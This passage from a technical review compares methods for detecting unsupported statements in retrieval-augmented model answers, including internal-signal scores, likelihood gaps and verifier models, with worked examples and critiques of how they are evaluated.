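Combining the context and knowledge scores always helped, but the size of the gain varied widely. The token version had AUCs of 0.733, 0.818 and 0.752 on RAGTruth, mostly because of the context score. Adding the knowledge score raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 over the context score alone.

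The margins over other detectors were also modest on RAGTruth. For Llama-2-7B, the best alternative was RAGAS, which uses a GPT model to check each statement against the documents and had an AUC of 0.729. On Dolly, the margins over the best alternatives were larger for the two Llama 2 models, at 0.08 and 0.12, but Dolly has only about 100 examples.

Sun and colleagues also had to choose the heads, layers and weights separately for each model and dataset. On RAGTruth, the token version used one head and 10 layers for Llama-2-7B, but three heads and 30 of the 32 layers for Llama-3-8B. Using nearly every layer is hard to reconcile with the idea that the damage happens mainly in later layers.

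Results from another model family confirm part of the account. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed the chunk-level scores with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on questions about company financial reports. Context scores were again higher for supported text, and knowledge scores in later feed-forward layers were higher for unsupported text. But they found no connection with copying heads, so they trained a classifier on the scores from all heads and layers.

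The classifier had an F1 score of 0.75 both on the small model's own answers and on answers by GPT-4.1 mini. Its precision was 0.64 and 0.63 respectively, so more than a third of the answers it flagged were supported. GPT-5 had higher F1 scores, 0.84 and 0.77, when simply asked whether each answer was faithful to the documents. Tan and colleagues work for Pegasi AI, which sells tools for detecting unsupported answers. Their labels came from another detector and two language models.

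### LUMINA

In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object that ReDeEP needs tuning for every model and dataset. They also argue that Sun and colleagues showed that ReDeEP's scores are related to hallucination, but not that they measure the use of documents or memory. LUMINA avoids the tuning by using the model's predictions instead of selected heads and layers.

To measure document use, LUMINA compares the scorer's next-token distribution under the retrieved documents with its distribution under documents from an unrelated question. The distance between them is the maximum mean discrepancy. With the cosine-based version that Yeh and colleagues chose, it simplifies to

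document use = ½ × |m − m′|²

where m is the average of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, here scaled to length 1), weighted by each token's probability under the retrieved documents, and m′ is the same average under the unrelated ones.

The distance is small when probability moves between tokens with similar embeddings. Suppose the hotel's sheet makes "£14" certain. If unrelated documents make "£20" certain, and the two prices have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the distance is 0.1. If they make "free" certain, and its similarity to "£14" is 0.2, the distance is 0.8. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum in both cases. A small distance is sensible for synonyms, but the difference between £14 and £20 would matter to a guest.

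LUMINA measures memory use by how late the layers settle on a token. It takes the token that the finished model considers most probable and uses the logit lens to find that token's probability after each earlier layer. If pₗ is the probability after layer l, p the final probability and Hₗ the entropy of layer l's distribution (higher when the layer is less certain), then

memory use = Σ l × (1 − min(pₗ/p, 1)) / Σ (l/Hₗ)

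with both sums over all layers except the last. In a model with four layers, suppose the token has half its final probability after layer 1 and all of it after layers 2 and 3. The numerator is 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. If the token instead has almost no probability until layer 3, where it reaches half, the numerator is 1 + 2 + 1.5, or 4.5. With an entropy of 2 at every layer, the denominator is 3, so the scores are 0.17 and 1.5. If the entropy is only 1, the denominator doubles and the late token's score falls to 0.75. The score therefore rises with uncertainty as well as with lateness.

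Yeh and colleagues then multiply the memory score by the probability of the token the model wrote, divided by that of the most probable token. This can make a wrong answer look less suspicious than the right one when the model picks an unlikely token by chance. For example, if the correct price, "£14", has a probability of 0.8 and the model picks "£20" at 0.04, the memory score at that position shrinks to a twentieth of its value. The document score is the same for both prices because it compares predictions made before the choice.

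The final score gives document use and memory use equal weight and averages the result over the answer. It requires no labelled examples and only two passes of the scorer.

#### Checking what the scores measure

To show that the scores measure what they are meant to, Yeh and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on four models with RAGTruth:

- document use should be higher when the model has retrieved documents than when it has none;
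- document use should be higher in summaries than in answers to questions;
- memory use should be higher without documents than with them;
- memory use should be higher when a model turns structured data into text than when it summarises.

All four predictions held for every model, with p-values below 0.001. This improves on ReDeEP, which had no comparable validation, but the paper goes too far in concluding that a score that passes must reflect the use in question. Other quantities could pass too. For instance, a model without documents is probably less certain of its next word, so a plain measure of uncertainty might well satisfy the third prediction. The tests also used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even small differences statistically significant.

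#### Detection results

The table compares the whole-answer AUCs of LUMINA, ReDeEP as Yeh and colleagues ran it, and length-normalised entropy, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its answer.

| Answers | LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.768 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.707 |
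| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-7B | 0.915 | 0.677 | 0.910 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-13B | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.919 |

LUMINA did better than ReDeEP everywhere except on Llama-3-8B, where ReDeEP was ahead by 0.005. LUMINA's results on HalluRAG look excellent, but entropy did almost as well on Llama-2-7B. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the HalluRAG test had only 79 answers per model, of which only 10 to 20 were unsupported, so a few different answers could change the AUC noticeably. HalluRAG also contains almost no facts that the models could have recalled from memory.

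Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 answers that LUMINA wrongly cleared and 50 that it wrongly flagged. GPT-5 attributed 64% of the wrongly cleared answers to summaries, in which the supported content outweighs the error in the average. Wrong labels in RAGTruth accounted for another 16% of the wrongly cleared answers and 32% of the wrongly flagged ones.

LUMINA also works when one model scores an answer that another model wrote, so it can be used with closed models. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B performed consistently as scorers on RAGTruth answers from seven models, including GPT-4. On answers written by Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B did as well as or better than Llama-3-8B itself. A scorer's layers cannot show what another model recalled, so this success suggests that the scores depend largely on how the answer relates to the documents and how predictable it is.

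### Dividing a token's probability among seven sources

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides a token's probability among the documents, the feed-forward layers and five other influences: the question, the answer so far, the current token, the initial token embedding and the final normalisation (a rescaling step just before the output).

One method reads off the token's probability after every step of the network, much as the logit lens does, and credits each step with the change it makes. The changes add up exactly to the final probability because every reading except the last cancels out. The method then divides each attention step's credit among its heads according to how much each head favours the token, and divides each head's share according to where it attends.

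Suppose an attention step raises the probability of "£14" from 0.10 to 0.40. One head is credited with 80% of the increase and places 90% of its attention on the documents. Another is credited with the other 20% and places 20% of its attention on the documents. The part of the increase credited to the documents is 0.30 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.23.

The shares can be wrong even when they add up to the exact total. The formula gives every head a positive percentage, so a head that made "£14" less likely would still be credited with making it more likely. Attention sinks also distort the split based on attention weights. The intermediate readings leave out the final normalisation, so any errors in them are included in that step's share.

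TPA also groups the shares by part of speech. A model needs no document to write "the" or "of", so a large feed-forward share is normal for such words but more suspicious for a name. Lu and colleagues average the seven shares within each of 18 word classes and train a classifier on the resulting 126 numbers. In the Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B, a small document share on nouns was one of the strongest signs of unsupported content.

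The signs of unsupported content differ between models, though. In Llama-3-8B, the most informative feature was the share attributed to the documents on prepositions. A large share attributed to normalisation on numbers was a sign of unsupported content in Llama-2-7B but of supported content in Llama-2-13B, so a rule learned on one model can be backwards on another.

On RAGTruth, TPA had AUCs of 0.787 and 0.868 on the two Llama 2 models, 0.821 on Llama-3-8B and 0.910 on Mistral-7B. These are higher than LUMINA's, but TPA was trained on labelled RAGTruth answers, unlike LUMINA. On Dolly, TPA had AUCs of 0.713, 0.816 and 0.761 on the three Llama models. The TPA paper's table makes ReDeEP look far worse on Dolly because it lists ReDeEP's correlation coefficients as AUCs. ReDeEP did better than TPA on both Llama 2 models, according to the AUCs that Sun and colleagues published.

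In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) also look beyond documents and memory. They trace each token's score backwards through the network, dividing it among the earlier tokens at every layer. They then combine the results into a graph linking each fragment of the answer to the fragments that influenced it most. Unsupported fragments drew more on the earlier answer and less on the documents than supported ones did.

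That pattern alone would flag "Two days come to £28". But the method is also partly a verifier, because a small language model then reads each fragment with the fragments linked to it and judges whether they agree. The model could clear the sentence by finding "£14" in the earlier text. The method had F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.82 on RAGTruth answers from two Llama models. An unsupported fragment may lend support to later ones, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not use the graph to follow errors from one fragment to the next.

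### Whether the memory scores measure memory

The case for ReDeEP's knowledge score rests on earlier research that found stored facts in feed-forward layers. But the score measures any change those layers make to the prediction, whatever its source. If a feed-forward layer helps calculate £28 from £14, the score rises even though the £14 price came from the sheet. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are proxies and may not be exact.

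The score also does not depend on the direction of the change. Suppose a feed-forward step lowers the probability of "£14" from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises that of "£20" from 0.4 to 0.8. The divergence is about 0.086. A step that does the reverse, moving the prediction towards the sheet, gets the same score.

LUMINA's memory score can count copied text as a product of memory because it tracks the prediction after whole layers, which include attention as well as feed-forward steps. If an attention head in a late layer copies "£14" from the sheet, the prediction settles late and the score attributes the token to memory.

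Uncertainty may explain much of what these scores detect. When Yeh and colleagues tested the two parts of their memory score separately, the entropy part had a higher AUC than the lateness part in all four models. A model that is guessing may keep revising its prediction until the last layers, and its guesses are more likely to be unsupported, whether or not it recalls any particular fact. Sun and colleagues' comparison also fits this explanation, since the knowledge score was lower for correct answers that the model already knew than for hallucinated ones.

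*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) replaced both of ReDeEP's scores with estimates of semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning of an answer varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. A simple classifier estimates this entropy from the model's internal state, and the memory score becomes the change in the estimate across a feed-forward step. Across three models and two datasets, its AUC differed from ReDeEP's by −0.001 to +0.025. A measure of uncertainty can therefore perform about as well as one intended to capture stored knowledge.

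Wang also switched off eight randomly chosen feed-forward steps, and the suspicion score fell. The drop doesn't show that the steps contained knowledge, because a step with no output leaves the model's state unchanged and so has a memory score of zero by definition.

A better test would keep the documents and the type of question the same and vary only whether the model had memorised the fact. If the memory score rose for memorised facts even when the answers were equally certain and well supported, that would be good evidence that the score measures recall. None of these papers reports such a test, so for now a high memory score is better treated as a warning sign of unknown cause than as evidence that a sentence came from memory.

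### When the documents are wrong or incomplete

ReDeEP and LUMINA assume that the documents are relevant, correct and sufficient to answer the question, and TPA assumes that they contain relevant information. Under those conditions, a model has little need to add facts from memory, so signs of memory use are suspicious. In practice, retrieved documents often don't meet those conditions.

If the documents don't contain the answer, the best reply may be to say so. "The sheet does not mention a pool" is a good answer, but no sentence on the sheet states it, and the model has to consider the whole sheet to reach it. Yeh and colleagues found that LUMINA raised false alarms when a model said it could not answer from vague or irrelevant documents. GPT-5 attributed 24% of the sampled false alarms to poor documents.

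When the documents are wrong, the suspicion score is low for an answer that repeats the error and high for one that corrects it from memory. If the sheet gives an old address for the Louvre and the assistant supplies the right one, the warning would lead a guest to distrust the correct address.

Yeh and colleagues tested LUMINA with imperfect documents by removing up to 30% of the sentences from the retrieved documents and adding up to 30% of the retrieved documents' sentences to the unrelated ones. Performance stayed roughly stable for three models and fell substantially for Llama-2-13B. But the test reused answers, and their labels, that the models had written with the full documents available. It therefore shows that the scores tolerate some missing text, but doesn't show that they work for answers written without the necessary evidence. A system whose search often returns the wrong documents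 would need to check separately that the documents contain an answer before relying on these scores.

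## How accurately low scores find unsupported sentences

Published results for the likelihood gap, ContextCite, attention detectors and internal scores come from different answers and labels, so they don't show whether a low score is a better warning than having a second model, a verifier, check each sentence against the documents. Bouke's study (October 2026) addresses this most directly because it tests low-dependence scores and verifiers on the same sentences.

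### One set of sentences for every method

Bouke drew samples from three test sets. The RAGTruth sample has 600 responses, half of which contain some unsupported text, and 534 of its 4,191 sentences are unsupported. The TofuEval sample has 884 summaries of council meetings, and 446 of its 2,415 sentences are unsupported. The RAGBench sample has 598 answers to questions from six fields, and 776 of its 2,951 sentences are unsupported.

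About 60% of the source documents went into a development set and the rest into a test set, with all answers about the same document kept in the same set. Otherwise, a classifier could do well on the test set by recognising the wording of documents used in its training.

The six scorers had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and came from four model families. None had written the answers. Bouke split each context into five chunks and ran the scorer seven times per answer, once with the full context, once with none and once with each chunk missing. Two detectors came out of these passes:

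- The likelihood gap alone, which needs only two of the seven passes and no training.
- A combined classifier, a logistic regression on six measures of dependence together with the sentence's length and its perplexity. The six measures are the gap, three summaries of the single-chunk drops, and two Jensen–Shannon divergences. Perplexity measures how improbable the scorer finds the sentence with the documents present.

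The study compares these with ContextCite and four verifiers. The first verifier is an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The second and third, AlignScore and MiniCheck, were trained specifically to check text against a source. The fourth, the judge, is a general-purpose language model with 14 billion parameters, prompted to say whether the documents support a sentence. Its score is the probability it gives to "supported", so it can rank sentences as well as classify them.

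Bouke left out LettuceDetect, a model that marks unsupported tokens, because its developers trained it on RAGTruth. Bouke also left out ReDeEP and LUMINA on the grounds that they need the internals of the model that wrote the answer, although both can run on a second model.

### What the comparison found

The table gives the AUC for single sentences, with the 14-billion-parameter scorer and the best version of each method.

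| Method | What it measures | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap | Dependence | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | Dependence | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Combined classifier | Mostly dependence | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Entailment model | Support | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | Support | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | Support | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
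| Language-model judge | Support | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

On RAGTruth, the gap ranks an unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a supported one in about three out of four pairs, and the judge does so in about six out of seven. Perplexity alone had an AUC of 0.657 and sentence length alone 0.548, so the gap's accuracy doesn't come only from how surprising or long a sentence is. The choice of scorer made little difference, with AUCs between 0.717 and 0.745 for the six scorers.

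Low dependence is therefore a moderate sign of missing support, and the best verifiers are clearly better at detecting it. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck and the judge beat the combined classifier by more than chance could explain. On TofuEval, MiniCheck, the judge and AlignScore all did. Among the verifiers, only the entailment model did worse than the gap on RAGTruth.

Every method did poorly on RAGBench, and only the judge clearly beat the combined classifier. Bouke attributes the gap's poor results to questions that the scorer can answer from memory. That cannot explain why AlignScore and MiniCheck also did badly, since they compare the sentence with the documents. The RAGBench labels, which GPT-4 wrote, may have affected the results of all the methods, and so may the cuts Bouke made to the text. Bouke cut contexts at 1,800 tokens and answers at 256, which removed text from 23.4% of the cases.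 A sentence looks unsupported if its evidence was cut, whichever method is used. The question format is probably not the cause, because the combined classifier had an AUC of 0.800 on RAGTruth's questions.

### Which parts of the method matter

Scoring each sentence by its own gap, rather than by the average gap of the whole answer, raised the AUC from 0.690 to 0.745 on RAGTruth, from 0.668 to 0.700 on TofuEval and from 0.535 to 0.603 on RAGBench. Sentence gaps also helped find answers containing any unsupported sentence. On RAGTruth, scoring an answer by its lowest sentence gap gave an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.736 for its average gap. On TofuEval, the two figures were 0.697 and 0.608. On RAGBench the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

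The combined classifier found contradictions (AUC 0.777) about as well as baseless additions (AUC 0.770). This is surprising because a sentence that misreads the documents, such as "Breakfast starts at 7 on Saturday", still depends heavily on them, so a dependence score should miss it. Some contradicted sentences, as in the David Baker example, have negative gaps, which a low-gap detector catches. The classifier also uses perplexity, which can be high for a sentence that the documents make improbable. Bouke reports this comparison only for the combined classifier, so the gap alone may be worse at finding contradictions.

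Measures from removing single chunks improved detection only a little. The two measures that use only the full and empty contexts together had an AUC of 0.753, and adding the four single-chunk measures raised it to 0.763. The measures based on divergence were weak by themselves, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.61.

The extra passes are more useful for showing a reader where to look for a sentence's support. For 120 supported sentences, three annotators examined the chunk whose removal lowered the sentence's probability most. They judged that it fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly in 82.5%. In a larger sample, a language model rated the chosen chunk as at least partly supporting the sentence 88.1% of the time, compared with 16.4% for a random chunk from the same context.

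A weak detector can still be useful if it catches what a stronger one misses. Bouke tested this by training a classifier on each verifier's score together with the six dependence measures. On RAGTruth, the entailment model improved from 0.721 to 0.793. When checking one chunk at a time, AlignScore improved from 0.765 to 0.815 and MiniCheck from 0.792 to 0.832. MiniCheck with the whole context barely improved, from 0.831 to 0.832. The judge fell from 0.853 to 0.844 on RAGTruth and from 0.881 to 0.851 on TofuEval.

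These results suggest that the dependence measures mainly make up for the verifier not seeing the whole context. A verifier that reads one chunk at a time can miss support spread over several chunks, while the likelihood gap reflects all the chunks together. With the measures added, chunk-by-chunk MiniCheck did as well as MiniCheck with the whole context, which the measures did not improve.

### Accuracy against cost

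Bouke estimated the compute per sentence in GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) by multiplying the number of passes, the number of tokens processed and the size of the model.

| Method | AUC on RAGTruth | GFLOPs per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap, 1.5B scorer | 0.717 | 429 |
| MiniCheck, whole context | 0.831 | 717 |
| Combined classifier, 14B scorer | 0.773 | 17,897 |
| Language-model judge, 14B | 0.853 | 20,376 |

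The judge uses a lot of compute because it is a large model that rereads the documents for every sentence. Calculating the gap takes two passes for the whole answer, however many sentences it has, and works almost as well with a small scorer. It uses about one forty-seventh as much compute as the judge.

Comparison with MiniCheck weakens the case for choosing the gap to save compute. MiniCheck needs about 1.7 times the compute of the small scorer, but its AUC is 0.114 higher. A larger scorer doesn't strengthen the case, because compute rises in proportion to model size. Calculating the gap with the 14-billion-parameter scorer should take roughly 4,000 GFLOPs, more than five times as much as MiniCheck, and gives an AUC of 0.745.

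The gap's remaining advantage is that computing it requires no verifier or labelled examples, although choosing a cut-off still requires some labelled examples. This matters most where the available verifiers are poorly suited to the documents, for instance in a specialised field unlike their training data.

Verifiers are also improving. *FaithLens* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter verifier that outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on 12 tasks of this kind at much lower cost. Checking the documents can therefore achieve more than a 14-billion-parameter judge does.

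### Trained detectors on unfamiliar data

Trained detectors may not work on data unlike their training set. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) tested LettuceDetect and Lookback Lens on RAGTruth's questions and on a new dataset, RAGognize. Like HalluRAG, RAGognize contains questions about facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, posed both with and without the passage that contains the answer. The paper also tested its own detector, RAGognizer, a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write answers and flag unsupported tokens at the same time. The figures are AUCs for single tokens.

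| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.956 | 0.610 |
| RAGognizer, trained on RAGognize | 0.903 | 0.933 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained for each dataset | 0.854 | 0.778 |
| Perplexity, untrained | 0.646 | 0.584 |

LettuceDetect was nearly perfect on data like its training data but little better than perplexity on the other kind. Bouke was right to leave it out, since including it would have made trained detectors look much better than they are on new data. Lookback Lens beat LettuceDetect on RAGognize, but only Lookback Lens had been trained on examples from that dataset. RAGognizer did better than LettuceDetect on unfamiliar data, although its AUC fell to 0.770 on a third dataset. Ridder and colleagues did not test the likelihood gap or ContextCite, so the table does not show whether an untrained dependence score would have beaten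 LettuceDetect on the new data.

Lookback Lens had an AUC of 0.854, which also supports the suspicion that the cut-off largely caused its very low F1 scores in Ogasa and Arase's test. However, the two tests took their attention weights from different models.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared ReDeEP, an internal detector, with verifiers on their harder dataset, TRIVIA+. It has 3,224 human-labeled answers, with contexts of up to 94,000 characters. ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.766 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge and 0.777 for a 7-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned on the dataset. ReDeEP has to store the full attention weights, which did not fit in the memory of a 95-gigabyte graphics card for 14% to 22% of the answers. Those answers got a neutral score, which probably lowered ReDeEP's AUC.

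The verifiers also did worse on long contexts. The judge's F1 score fell from 0.712 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 for those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. Part of the drop occurred because unsupported answers were rarer among the long contexts (28% against 40%), and F1 tends to fall when the target is rarer. Bouke's study has no comparable figures, and its 1,800-token limit rules out very long contexts.

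### Why published AUCs cannot be lined up

Ranking detectors by their RAGTruth AUCs from different papers can mislead, because the test conditions may differ. MiniCheck's AUC is 0.831 in Bouke's study, which tested single sentences from all three RAGTruth tasks. It is 0.631 in the study by Ridder and colleagues, which tested whole answers to questions and used a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck.

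Results for SAPLMA, a classifier trained on a model's hidden states, vary almost as much. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.711 for it on RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested it and 21 other detectors, most of which use hidden states or repeated sampling. All 22 had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

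Several differences between studies can produce gaps of this size.

A detector's AUC can change just because it is tested on whole answers instead of sentences. With the same scorer and test documents, Bouke's likelihood gap has an AUC of 0.745 for sentences and 0.814 for answers. The higher AUC for answers doesn't mean the detector is better at finding the faulty sentence.

**Mixing tasks.** RAGTruth's business descriptions contain far more errors than its other texts. Among Llama-2-7B's responses, 86% of the descriptions had unsupported content, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, therefore tested a rule that flags only business descriptions, and flags all of them. The rule ignores what the response says, yet its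 AUC was 0.712, compared with 0.732 for ReDeEP's token version on the same responses. When each task was scored separately, ReDeEP's AUC was only 0.636 on questions and 0.577 on summaries, and its 0.395 on business descriptions was worse than guessing.

Much of ReDeEP's published accuracy on these responses may therefore come from recognising the type of task. Bouke's combined classifier did better on the same check, with an AUC of 0.800 on questions, 0.775 on summaries and 0.736 on business descriptions, close to the 0.773 for all three together. Each task had only 37 to 121 unsupported sentences, so these figures are too imprecise to show which task is easiest.

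Some test sets contain errors that researchers asked a model to make, which are much easier to detect than natural errors. The fine-tuned model of Chen and colleagues had an AUC of 0.999 on HaluEval, a set with requested errors, and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached 0.98 on HaluEval with a simple comparison of word use, without a language model.

**Mistakes in the labels.** *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth samples by two independent annotators, who marked more hallucinations than the original labels did. Missed errors lower every detector's AUC, and they hurt good detectors most. If a share ε of the sentences labelled "supported" are really unsupported, and the missed ones are a random selection, then

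measured AUC = (1 − ε) × true AUC + ε/2

because a detector has no reason to rank one unsupported sentence above another. With ε at 5%, a true AUC of 0.90 appears as 0.88, one of 0.745 appears as 0.733, and a perfect detector gets 0.975.

Labels from a language model can instead inflate the score of a detector that works in a similar way. Chen and colleagues tested a language-model judge with three examples in its prompt. It had an F1 score of 0.692 against human labels and 0.929 against labels produced by a language model. RAGBench's GPT-4 labels could inflate the scores of language-model judges for the same reason, which is another reason for caution about the judge's lead there.

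**Training and tuning.** Xiong and colleagues trained a detector on labelled RAGTruth answers. On RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B, it had an AUC of 0.841, against 0.746 for ReDeEP. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.83 for another trained detector and compares it with the same ReDeEP figure. Neither margin shows that the new signals are better, because training on examples from the test set's source is itself an advantage. Methods that learn no weights from labels can also depend on tuning. When Dubanowska and colleagues ran ReDeEP on Dolly with Llama-3-8B, its AUC was 0.622 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

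Detectors that use a model's attention or hidden states may do better on answers which that model wrote. Chen and colleagues found that ReDeEP, run on Llama-2-13B, had an AUC of 0.798 for that model's own answers and 0.727 for answers from all six RAGTruth models. With Llama-2-7B, the drop was only 0.01. A detector's AUC on an open model's own answers therefore doesn't show how well it would work when that model is used to audit a closed one.

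The judge in Bouke's study gives a probability, while the one in Chen and colleagues' study gives only a yes or no. Yes-or-no scores leave many pairs tied, and the AUC is then the average of the share of unsupported answers that the judge flags and the share of supported ones that it clears. The same judge would usually have a higher AUC if it gave a probability.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes no direct comparison with LettuceDetect or MiniCheck because the training data, settings and measures differ. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets using the same prompts, answers and labelling method. They found that the ranking changed with the task and the model. Access to a model's internals raised the best results but did not improve results reliably. They labelled answers by whether they were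 correct rather than whether the documents supported them, so the detectors may rank differently at finding unsupported answers.

### Answers from newer models

Most of these tests use answers from models released in 2023 or 2024, and newer models can make far fewer errors. On RAGognize, Ridder and colleagues found unsupported content in 57% of answers from Llama-2-7B and 5.6% of those from Qwen3-4B, a smaller, newer model. The AUC does not depend on how rare errors are, but it will change if the remaining errors are harder to spot.

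Tan and colleagues provide some evidence that language-model judges have more trouble catching unsupported answers from more capable models. Their judges caught most of the unsupported answers by Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, but missed many more by GPT-4.1 mini, released in 2025. The share caught fell from 93% to 66% for GPT-5, from 86% to 40% for GPT-4.1, and from 73% to 18% for Llama-3.3-70B. The classifier built on context and memory scores still caught 94% of GPT-4.1 mini's unsupported answers, but it also raised many false alarms.

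The labels make it hard to tell whether that contrast favours internal scores for newer models. LettuceDetect produced the labels, and Tan and colleagues kept an answer if at least one of two language models agreed with its label. LettuceDetect did poorly on unfamiliar data in the test by Ridder and colleagues, so some of the errors that the judges "missed" may have been supported sentences that LettuceDetect had mislabelled. The classifier also learned from LettuceDetect's labels and could have picked up its mistakes.

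## Correct answers that come from the model's memory

Bouke suspected that the likelihood gap did badly on RAGBench because the scorer could answer some of the questions without the documents. Supported sentences that the model would have written anyway, like "The Louvre holds the *Mona Lisa*", get low scores for the same reason.

### Why known facts score near zero

The likelihood gap has a ceiling. No token can have a probability above 1, so its log-probability with the documents cannot exceed 0. It follows that

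gap(S) ≤ −(1/n) × Σ log p(rₜ | Q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

The right-hand side depends only on how well the scorer predicts the sentence without the documents. If every token has a probability of 0.99 without them, the gap cannot exceed 0.01. The limit is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 3.91 at 0.02. Even a document that states the fact word for word can barely raise the score of a sentence to which the scorer already gives a high probability.

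Leave-one-out drops have the same ceiling. ContextCite's logit does not, but this helps only with short answers.

A fact the model already knows also behaves like a fact that appears in two passages, except that one copy is in the model's memory, where ablating passages cannot remove it.

Irrelevant documents produce the same low score. The average probabilities for the three sentences in the table are invented. The Louvre used to offer free entry on the first Sunday of the month, and in this example the model learned that in training.

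| Sentence | On the sheet? | Probability with the sheet | Probability without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre holds the *Mona Lisa*" | Yes | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| "The hotel has a rooftop pool" | No | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "The Louvre is free on the first Sunday of the month" | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The gap cannot distinguish these sentences. The probabilities themselves help a little, since the scorer assigns a much lower probability to the invented pool than to the painting, and Bouke's combined classifier uses this information in the form of perplexity. But the scorer learned both the painting and the outdated rule, so only a check against the sheet can tell those two apart.

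### Changing what a model knows

A clean test of this problem needs two models, only one of which knows a given fact. Trinh and colleagues made such pairs by fine-tuning (further training) Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They kept a second collection out of the training.

Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with a context of six passages, three from the training collection and three from the held-out one. For each question, a search found ten candidate passages of about 500 tokens in each collection, and GPT-4o's ratings of their relevance to the question determined which three to keep. GPT-4o then joined the shuffled passages into one continuous document, with instructions to keep every fact and add none.

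ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley scored the passages by measuring what happens when text is removed. These methods can give a supporting passage a score of zero when the model can answer from memory. The usual tests don't expose this problem because they also measure the effects of removing text. On TyDi QA, for example, ContextCite's scores for Llama-3-8B had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.97, which means they predicted those effects almost perfectly, but a high LDS doesn't rule out zero scores for supporting passages.

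Trinh and colleagues therefore measured whether the model answered correctly. If A(x) is the base model's accuracy with context x, and "top" means the k highest-scoring passages, then

sufficiency = [A(top only) − A(nothing)] / [A(everything) − A(nothing)]

necessity = [A(everything) − A(everything except top)] / [A(everything) − A(nothing)]

Suppose the model answers 40% of the questions correctly with no context, 60% with the full context, 52% with only the top passage and 56% with every passage except the top one. The full context adds 20 points. The top passage alone adds 12, so its sufficiency is 12/20, or 0.6. Removing it loses 4, so its necessity is 4/20, or 0.2. The paper combines the two scores as a geometric mean, which is 0.35 here.

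The consistency metric compares a method's passage rankings for the base and fine-tuned models. Half the weight goes to whether the two rankings have the same top passage, a quarter to the overlap between their top two, and so on. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B with k = 1.

| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Combined | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
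| ContextCite | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| TokenShapley | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The top passage was often enough on its own but seldom necessary, probably because the other five passages contained much of the same information. TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of the nine pairings of model and k, but its rankings were among the least consistent.

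Consistency ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across all methods and models. Two random orderings of six passages would score a little over 0.3, so some of the rankings after fine-tuning were nearly unrelated to those before it. Some of this instability may be unrelated to the facts the model learned, since any fine-tuning can change a model's probabilities. Researchers could measure how much by comparing these results with those from a model fine-tuned on unrelated text.

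The accuracy figures are also coarse. For Llama-3-8B, every sufficiency and necessity value for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one-eighth. This suggests either that the context helped with very few questions or that the calculation used heavily rounded accuracies.

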